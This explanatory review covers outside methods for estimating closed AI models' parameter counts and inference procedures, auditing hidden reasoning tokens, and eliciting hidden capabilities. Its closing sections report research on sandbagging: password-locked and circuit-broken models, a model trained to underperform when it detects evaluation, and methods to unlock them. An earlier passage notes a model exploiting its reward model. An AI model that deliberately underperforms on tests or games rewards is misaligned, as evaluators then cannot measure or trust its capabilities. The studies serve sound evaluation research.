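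Batching makes size estimates based on speed especially hard to interpret for mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer sends a token to eight of its 128 experts, or 6%. If 32 customers' tokens chose their experts at random, together they would use about 87% of the layer's experts at every step. Speed would therefore depend on the active parameters when a server handles a single customer, and on something closer to the total when it is busy. An outsider who doesn't know the batch size can't tell which of the two counts the estimate describes.

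Price depends even more on batch size. If the server costs $16 an hour and writes 100 tokens per second for each of 40 customers, a million tokens cost $1.11 to produce. With only ten customers, they cost $4.44. The model and the speed each customer sees are the same in both cases. The provider then adds a profit margin or accepts a loss, and usually discloses neither. A low price is therefore weak evidence of a small model. A price that stays low at several competing companies would be better evidence, but only the developer and its partners serve a closed model.

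### Counting obscure facts

Li, the chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, proposed a method that doesn't depend on the server. A model can't work out the year a small town was founded, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem, so it has to store the year in its parameters. Earlier research had estimated that a model can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits.

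These figures don't directly give a model's size, because even a tiny model could store the answers to a short test. At nine bits each, 1,400 answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters. The method instead assumes that models learn common facts before rare ones, so a model that knows very rare facts probably knows many others. Li measured how knowledge of rare facts rises with size in models whose size is public.

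The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, a harder one asks for the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one of the hardest asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li sorted the questions by testing six models of increasing size on them and placing each question in the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly. Questions that none of the six could answer went into the top tier.

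The score A is the average accuracy over the seven tiers. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, it followed

A ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves this for N. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives 10^((0.826 − 0.242)/0.159), or about 4,700 billion parameters. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Each additional point of accuracy raises the estimate by about 16%, so small changes in the score matter.

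The formula accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910), but the largest model is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and almost any test of knowledge would separate them. The prediction error is more informative. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. In the worst misses, the method estimated about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

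For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the active number (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41), which makes sense if the experts store different facts. An estimate from facts and one from speed may therefore differ without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities. Li suggests combining the two methods to narrow the range.

### Refusals, reasoning and scoring

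A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. By the formula, the 21.5-point drop would make the newer model more than twenty times smaller. More cautious training is a much more likely explanation. The estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, with an interval from 74 to 753 billion, is probably too low for the same reason. Li treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. The stated interval doesn't cover this error well, because he excluded open-weight models with extreme refusal rates from the calibration.

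The inference procedure also affects the estimate. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 17.3 points, which would multiply its estimated size by twelve even though its parameters were the same. This was the largest gain among 30 comparisons, and the average was 2.3 points. Secret web searches could inflate the estimate even more. Li thinks the models he tested are unlikely to have searched the web, because none answered more than about 28% of the hardest questions.

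The estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 is also outside the range of the calibration. The largest model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, and hardly any others have a trillion or more, so the estimate assumes that the line stays straight up to almost three times the size of that model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could now be used to test part of that assumption.

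The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reproduced the analysis and found two main problems. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name. The scoring code also differed from the paper's description. Wrong answers lost points, so a model that guessed a lot could have a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero.

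Raising negative scores to zero helped small models most, because they guess more often when they don't know the answer. This moved their scores closer to those of large models and flattened the fitted line. On a flatter line, a given lead in score corresponds to a larger difference in size, so the estimates for the best models went up. After correcting both problems, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They warned against relying on that figure too, and took the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

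Li replied in a comment on their post that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted the paper. He listed other reasonable choices of scoring and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 of 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

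The revised version removes 89 doubtful questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, so scores cannot be negative. It also gives estimates of GPT-5.5's size, in trillions of parameters, under other scoring rules.

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero | Negative tier scores kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| −0.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

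The estimates still differ by a factor of five. The lowest deserve less weight because the formula fits the open models much worse when negative scores are kept under a heavy penalty, with an R² of 0.72 at a penalty of −2. Small penalties with negative scores raised to zero fit slightly better than no penalty, but Li chose no penalty because it leaves no setting to adjust toward a preferred answer. That is a good reason for a standard rule, but it does not show that 4.7 trillion is closer to the truth than 2.2 trillion. A direct check would require a developer to disclose the size of a large closed model.

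### What a recovered size says about capability

Even an exact parameter count would leave much of a model's capability unexplained. Li compared size with published scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for 30 open-weight models. Size accounted for 52% of the variation in these scores, compared with 90% for the same models' scores on obscure facts. For a given size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month as training methods improved. Scores on obscure facts hardly changed, which Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed under several other specifications. Scores on obscure facts are therefore useful for estimating size, but size predicts reasoning much less well.

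A recovered size doesn't determine training compute either. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training text, while the test of facts estimates total parameters. About 3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters are active for any one token, and about 11% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. If GPT-5.5's active share were between those two, its estimated interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion total parameters would imply between 46 billion and 1.7 trillion active parameters. Training compute would then be uncertain by a factor of more than 30, even if the amount of text were known exactly.

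DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores on mathematics problems varied by more than 60 points depending on its reasoning mode, so even a perfect estimate of its size would not have narrowed that range.

Size estimates can help explain why one product outperforms another. GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5 on obscure facts, which suggests that it does not have many more parameters. Li also found that when both models answered a question about a rare fact wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, whereas the median for models from different companies was zero. If the two products do use the same parameters, any difference in their benchmark scores comes from how OpenAI runs the model.

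Comparing two systems' mistakes does not settle whether they share a model. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions that both got wrong, above the 30% that Li uses as the threshold for a shared model. The two come from different companies, so chance or similar training data may explain the match. A comparison with more questions could help show whether GPT-6 Astra Pro is a different model from Astra or the same model with a larger budget.

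## Working out a secret inference procedure from outside

Speed and price help outsiders estimate a model's size, and they also give some information about its inference procedure. The number of tokens billed and the variation between repeated answers to the same question give some information about the procedure too.

### What tokens, delay, price and variation can separate

| Observation | What it can indicate | What else could cause it |
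|---|---|---|
| Billed tokens | How much text the system wrote | Padding, or attempts left off the bill |
| Delay | Whether it wrote the text in one line or several at once | Queues, faster hardware |
| Price per token | Extra work that the token count leaves out | A larger model or a higher profit margin |
| Variation between repeated answers | Voting among several attempts | A setting that makes the model less random |

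The delay before an answer is the most useful clue for telling long reasoning from parallel attempts. Suppose a service generates 100 tokens per second on each line of reasoning and charges $10 per million tokens.

| Procedure | Billed tokens | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of 64,000 tokens | 64,000 | $0.64 | 640 seconds |
| Four parallel lines of 16,000 | 64,000 | $0.64 | 160 seconds |
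| Sixteen parallel lines of 4,000 | 64,000 | $0.64 | 40 seconds |

The bill is the same for all three, apart from a few tokens for choosing among the parallel answers. If a system writes B tokens in t seconds, and no single line can run faster than v tokens per second, then the average number of lines running at once is at least

B / (v × t).

Given a reasonable upper limit for v, a short delay rules out a single line. But a long delay doesn't rule out parallel attempts, because the server may have run them one after another or kept the request waiting.

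Variation between answers is harder to use. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B otherwise. A system that takes a majority vote among 25 attempts will give A about 85% of the time. An outsider could detect the difference by asking repeatedly, but only by comparing the results with single attempts from the same model.

### The guesses about o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes and try other approaches in its chain of thought. It did not say whether it had rewarded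 final answers or each step, or what it had varied to produce the graph for answering-time compute.

The scores came from several procedures. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same conditions as the human contestants. That system sampled many programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, but would have scored 156 if it had chosen at random.

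Outsiders could also time o1-preview, the early release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle for o1-preview and 0.3 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about as accurate. The longer time suggested that o1-preview did much more work per answer, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell what kind of work it was.

Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, considered four possibilities, which they called "suspects":

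- Guess and check: the model writes many answers, and training reinforces the ones that pass a check.
- Process rewards: a second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning.
- Search: the system explores a tree of partial solutions, as AlphaZero does with moves.
- Learning to correct: the model trains on examples of noticing and repairing mistakes.

Several early guesses about OpenAI's o1 favoured step-by-step rewards or search. The newsletter Interconnects initially proposed that OpenAI rewarded individual steps in training, and that a checker compared possible next steps when the model answered. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) based its plan for reproducing o1 on four components: preparing the model, designing rewards, search and learning. As late as January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggested that OpenAI might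 use a controller to steer between branches of a tree of thoughts.

Others thought the procedure was simpler. *o1 a technical primer* held that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and had learned to search implicitly within one chain of thought. In December 2024, Interconnects reversed its position in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, arguing that reinforcement learning on checkable final answers could be enough. OpenAI could have produced even the test-time graph without search, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

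That method would work only with enough answers to each problem in every group. Models tend to write more on hard problems and still get them wrong, so simply comparing long answers with short ones could produce a falling curve. A reader of the newsletter also suggested that OpenAI might have used search during training, joined the failed and successful attempts into a single text, and taught the model to write such texts. The finished model would then write one line at a time, and its delay and token count would not reveal the search.

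### What DeepSeek-R1 settled

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, including the parameters and most of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its existing base model by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked whether each final answer was right, or ran the code against tests, and checked whether the answer used the required format. Correctness and format counted equally toward the reward, and the quality of the reasoning did not count.

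The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 use the correct format, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

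R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting raised it to 86.7%. These scores are close to o1's 74% and 83%. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown examples of either. DeepSeek then added training to make the reasoning readable and improve other skills. The resulting model, R1, performed about as well as OpenAI's December version of o1 on reasoning tasks.

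DeepSeek had also tried the methods that many outsiders expected. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, the team dropped process reward models because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The team abandoned Monte Carlo tree search partly because it could not train a good enough value model to guide the search.

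R1 therefore shows that a system can reach o1's level without tree search or step-by-step rewards, but OpenAI may have used a different procedure. The two systems started from different base models, and a better base model with a worse procedure could produce the same result.

R1 should still change the estimate, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that before seeing o1's scores, an outsider gives a 30% chance that OpenAI used the simple procedure and a 70% chance that it used search. The outsider also thinks the simple procedure would reach such scores with probability 0.2, and search with probability 0.8. After o1's launch, the chance that OpenAI used the simple procedure is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or 10%. R1 then shows that the simple procedure works, which raises the 0.2 to nearly 1 and the chance to 35%. If DeepSeek's failures with search also halve the 0.8 to 0.4,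 the chance rises to 52%, which still leaves the question almost evenly balanced.

The failures are also only weak evidence against tree search in general. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, which the paper describes as a record for its size, and the method used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. DeepSeek's attempt may have failed because of its scale or the details of its design.

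OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) provides some better evidence. It explains that the o1 system at the IOI sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and relied on hand-designed clustering and selection. The later o3 did better on the same contest with about 1,000 samples per problem and a much simpler selection method, submitting the 50 samples that had used the most test-time compute. It had learned to write a slow but reliable program as it reasoned and use it to check a faster one. The paper credits large-scale reinforcement learning for the improvement. This supports the simpler account of how the o-series reasons, but the paper doesn't disclose how OpenAI assigned rewards in training.

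### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

Outsiders had more information when OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the number of samples, the total tokens and, for the semi-private puzzles, the time taken. Dividing the token totals by the numbers of puzzles and samples gives the two middle columns.

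| Puzzles | Samples | Tokens per puzzle | Tokens per sample | Minutes per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 335,000 | 55,800 | 1.3 | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 57 million | 55,700 | 13.8 | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 278,000 | 46,300 | Not given | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 23.8 million | 23,200 | Not given | 91.5% |

On the semi-private puzzles, samples were the same length at both settings, so the extra computation apparently went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The response time supports this. Generating 57 million tokens in 13.8 minutes requires almost 69,000 tokens per second. If a single stream of text could run at no more than 200 tokens per second, at least 340 streams must have been running at once.

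The same calculation gives an oddly high speed for the six-sample run, about 4,300 tokens per second. That is more than 700 per sample, which would be very fast for a single line of reasoning from a large model. Each sample may have contained parallel work of its own, the hardware may have been unusually fast, or the reported time may be an average over puzzles that ran simultaneously. The public run with 1,024 samples doesn't fit the pattern either, because its samples were only half as long as those in the six-sample run.

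Chollet, who wrote the report, guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches, with a second model evaluating them. He called this speculation. He thought the search explained why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, but 1,024 separate samples of about 56,000 tokens each add up to that many without any tree search. The table doesn't show how the system turned those samples into an answer, so it could have used an evaluator model or a vote.

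The cost figures changed twice while the token counts stayed the same. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, put the original cost of the six-sample public run at $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price because o3's was unknown, which raised the figure to $66,772. Press coverage, such as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, treated this as news about the model. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The table's other three rows use the new price, but this run is still listed at $66,772 instead of about $8,900. Anyone who estimated o3's computation from the dollar figures alone would have been wrong by up to a factor of ten.

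The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the semi-private puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, with less test-time compute available and extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. Because all these things changed at once, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the drop of at least 23 points.

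At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure, because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the missing puzzles were probably harder. If every missing answer counts as wrong, the score is 30%. Anyone who times a service and gives up on slow requests will introduce the same bias.

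ARC Prize also looked for clues in the released models' speed. Most chain-of-thought systems had stayed near 30% on these puzzles, but o3 at medium effort scored well above that without being slow. ARC Prize suggested better sampling or other optimisation as possible reasons but could not check. The small models o3-mini and o4-mini wrote more tokens per second at low effort than at higher effort, which ARC Prize took as a sign of some difference in method, though the cause remained unclear.

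### Auditing the hidden tokens

All these calculations assume the token count is accurate, but the provider reports it and earns more when it is higher. In one o4-mini response, 2,624 of the 2,950 billed output tokens were hidden reasoning. Researchers at the University of Maryland have proposed two ways to check such counts.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, have the provider commit to its hidden text without revealing it. The audit has five steps:

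1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of a few hundred tokens. For each token, it computes a fingerprint, which is a list of numbers representing the token and its block. The auditor chooses the model that computes these numbers.
2. It turns each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes. It then hashes the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code remains, and sends that code to the auditor.
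3. If a customer is suspicious, the auditor asks for a few fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to recompute the final one. With 16,384 tokens, checking one fingerprint takes 14 neighbouring codes.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch a provider that pads real reasoning with cheap text.
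5. If the first blocks fail, the auditor tries others. If none passes, it flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the reasoning.

At best, CoIn detected 94.7% of inflated counts, averaged across the kinds of padding tested, when the provider had added three false tokens for every real one. With 10% false tokens, it detected 40.1%. Its relevance check also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, and its token check about 17% of genuine samples. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model the cases that the relevance check had got wrong, the model also misjudged 36.7% of the genuine blocks. Some real reasoning leads nowhere, so a system that explores many wrong paths may appear to be padding its bill.

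The first method needs the provider's cooperation at every step, and the second, PALACE, needs less. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer. The provider first releases some examples with their full reasoning. The training also uses GRPO, with a reward based on relative error, so predicting 3,000 tokens when the true number is 4,000 gives a reward of 0.75. A second, smaller model identifies the subject of each new question and selects a version of the predictor trained for it. The auditor then compares the prediction with the number of hidden tokens billed.

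The table gives PALACE's results with a predictor of three billion parameters.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the truth | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Programming | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medicine | 59% | 34% | 14% |

A customer would learn little from one surprising bill for a mathematics problem, since more than a third of accurate bills would differ from the prediction by over 33%. The method is better at checking totals over many questions, where errors partly cancel. Even with totals, a provider could add 5% without much risk of detection. A much cruder predictor, which used only the lengths of the question and answer, came within 33% on just 27% of the mathematics problems but had a smaller error in the total for every subject. Wang and colleagues think it had memorised the average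 lengths in the data. If so, it would fail for a customer whose questions were unusual.

Both groups tested their methods on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 because that text is public, and the PALACE group also used public reasoning from a smaller model trained on R1's output. To be audited this way, the developers of closed models would have to release some of the reasoning they chose to hide, or at least its fingerprints. Even a perfect audit would confirm only how much the system wrote, so the three procedures in the earlier example would all pass with a count of 64,000.

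### Deep Think, Pro models and recent replications

Many AI products now offer a mode that uses more computation, but their developers publish little about how it works. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 3 on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Deep Think would have to repeat the 96-token solution more than 1,400 times to use that many tokens, so it probably reasons at greater length, whether or not it also runs attempts in parallel. Response time could help show whether it does. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain of 138,000 tokens would take 23 minutes, so an answer after two minutes would mean that at least a dozen chains had run at once.

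OpenAI's Pro models are harder to analyse. ARC Prize could not get meaningful data from o1-pro in its study of response speed. The cost revision shows that o1-pro's price per token was about ten times the price first used for o3. Running ten attempts in parallel and billing for the tokens of only one would explain such a price, but a larger model or a higher margin would also explain it.

Outsiders can instead try to reproduce the results of a product whose inference procedure is secret. The company Poetiq published a harness that has Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly. The harness raised the model's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31 per puzzle, and ARC Prize verified the result. Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general versions of such refinement into their own services, where customers would no longer see it.

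The closest replications of secret systems have been in programming contests. Several developers claimed gold-medal performance at the IOI, often with undisclosed methods. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached that level on the 2025 contest with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Their method generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from them in turn. In September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* described a different method, which trains models further on programming problems and then has them improve their solutions over several rounds. The paper gives results for the 2025 and 2026 contests.

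A system can reach gold-medal performance by sampling widely from an existing model, or through special training followed by repeated correction. The medal alone can't show which of these, if either, a secret system used. A replication would be stronger evidence if it also matched the system's token use, response time and scores at several budgets. For the o3 preview, that would mean scoring close to 76% with six samples and 88% with 1,024, at about 56,000 tokens per sample. This is a stricter test because fewer procedures would match both scores than would match either one alone.

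## Finding capability that an evaluation missed

Outsiders can try to reproduce a published score, but the score may understate what the system can do. The testers may have used a poor prompt, a small budget or a tool that didn't work. Elicitation is the search for the performance that such a test missed.

### From cheap checks to fine-tuning

Elicitation normally starts with the checks that take the fewest resources. The last step is fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further on the task, which requires the most access.

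| Step | Access needed | Hidden capability it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fix spurious failures | Full records of the test runs | Skill masked by broken tools, refused requests or answers the grader misread |
| Improve prompts and tools | The ordinary interface | Skill that depends on how someone asks, or on having a calculator or browser |
| Raise the budget | An interface with high limits, and money | Skill at tasks that take many steps |
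| Allow several attempts | The interface, and a way to recognise a correct answer | Skill that the model shows only occasionally |
| Fine-tune | A fine-tuning service or the parameters, plus example answers or a grader | Skill that no known prompt brings out |

The order matters because a later step can mask a fault that an earlier one would have found. Suppose a model gives correct answers in a format that the grader can't read. Fine-tuning on a few examples would correct the format and sharply raise the score. The evaluator might then conclude that the model had a deeply hidden skill, when reading ten of its answers would have shown that the format was the problem.

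Prompts can affect a model's answers in ways that evaluators don't expect. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who always wrote like an expert would not see those worse answers.

Evaluators who raise the budget also need to know when to stop. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as its budget grows. The necessary budget can be very large. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

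A model may also underperform in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and better prompts or larger budgets may then reveal nothing.

### Locking a skill behind a password

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows how much skill is left to find. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding skills in their models. They say that a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the skill.

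They built each locked model in three steps:

1. They took a capable model and usually trained it further, to get a source of good answers to a task.
2. They trained a weaker model to attempt the same task, to get a source of poor answers.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the capable model to imitate the good answers when the prompt contained a password and the poor answers when it did not.

For programming, for example, a model with seven billion parameters learned to answer like a model with one billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without using the password. The result of any such attempt can be written as

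share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

Demonstrations worked very well. The four main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining the error in a faulty program, and multiple-choice questions of academic knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program. With enough examples, scores came close to those achieved with the password on every task except explaining errors.

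The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, ended up better than Llama but often far below their own level with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer people can write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

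Reinforcement learning needs only a grader. In one version, expert iteration, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. Results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever found a correct solution.

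How well this procedure works depends on how often the locked model is right at the start. If it is right 10% of the time, 640 attempts yield about 64 correct answers, which is the number the procedure keeps. If it is right 0.1% of the time, they yield less than one correct answer on average, and nearly all the training examples are wrong. Reinforcement learning can therefore miss a skill that the model never shows by chance.

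Real hidden skills may be harder to find than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues hid. They had trained the model that produced the poor answers to imitate the good ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. They had also added most of the locks by fine-tuning at the end of training. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. They did not measure how well prompting unlocks the skills, because they had not tried to build locks that resist it.

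### Later tests with locked models

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal state in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), that study found that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for programming, and changes to the internal state failed on both.

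UK AISI then ran a contest between two of its teams. One team trained five models per game, some with password locks that hid their full ability and some as harmless decoys, and the other tried to tell them apart. Either kind of model could also have a distracting quirk, such as a habit of using double negatives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the paper on the contest, reports that prompting did not reliably restore full performance, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did.

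*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. It covers the base and instruct versions of the open-weight model Mistral, with two kinds of lock. The second kind, circuit-breaking, trains the model to divert its internal processing when it starts to use the skill. The table gives accuracy in percent after each method.

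| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of parameters | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| The paper's own edits to the model | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

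Putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than either kind of fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model it did much worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also erratic, with scores on the password-locked base model varying between trials by 12 to 17 points around the average. The strength of the lock and the training details probably explain much of the disagreement with the UK contest. No method in the table scored highest on every lock, so an evaluator should try several and keep the highest score, and should not take one failed fine-tuning run as proof that the model has no hidden capability.

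Le and colleagues returned to the approach that had failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Let h be the list of numbers inside the model at one layer. They compared h when the model performed well with h when it performed badly, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v, scaled to length 1. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t*v,

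where t* is the usual value of h·v when the model performs well. They make this change at a few layers while the model runs and leave its parameters alone.

In one small Qwen model, h·v was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. Le and colleagues think earlier attempts failed because they pushed the value in the right direction but not far enough.

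On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It also recovered 99% in a model without a password that had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting failed on circuit-broken models, which divert their processing again after each change.

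The method needs only two to five pairs of good and bad runs, but Le and colleagues could produce the good runs because they knew the password or the trigger. A direction found for one kind of lock also did not work on another. An evaluator who suspects a hidden skill but has never seen the model use it would find the method much harder to apply.

### Drawn out or newly taught

If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, it may have had the skill all along, or the training may have taught it. In the UK contest, fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of the harmless decoys too, so a rise alone did not show that a model had been hiding a skill.

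One check is to consider how much the training could have taught the model. A single solved programming problem cannot teach a model to program, so if training on one raises the model's score on hundreds of others, the model almost certainly had the skill already. This argument is much weaker when the training used thousands of examples.

Training on one subject and testing on another is a stronger check. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one area of mathematics completely unlocked the others. In some cases, examples from one subject unlocked another even when the two had different passwords. Le and colleagues found their direction v using school science questions, then used it to recover hidden knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. Those questions don't contain that knowledge, so the model must already have had it.

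A third check is to give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the skill. Suppose both models start at 30%, and training raises the suspect model to 70% and the comparison model to 45%. About 15 points of the suspect model's 40-point rise could be new learning, and the other 25 are evidence that it already had the skill. The check requires a comparison model that learns equally fast, which is hard for outsiders to find when they don't know the suspect model's size or training.

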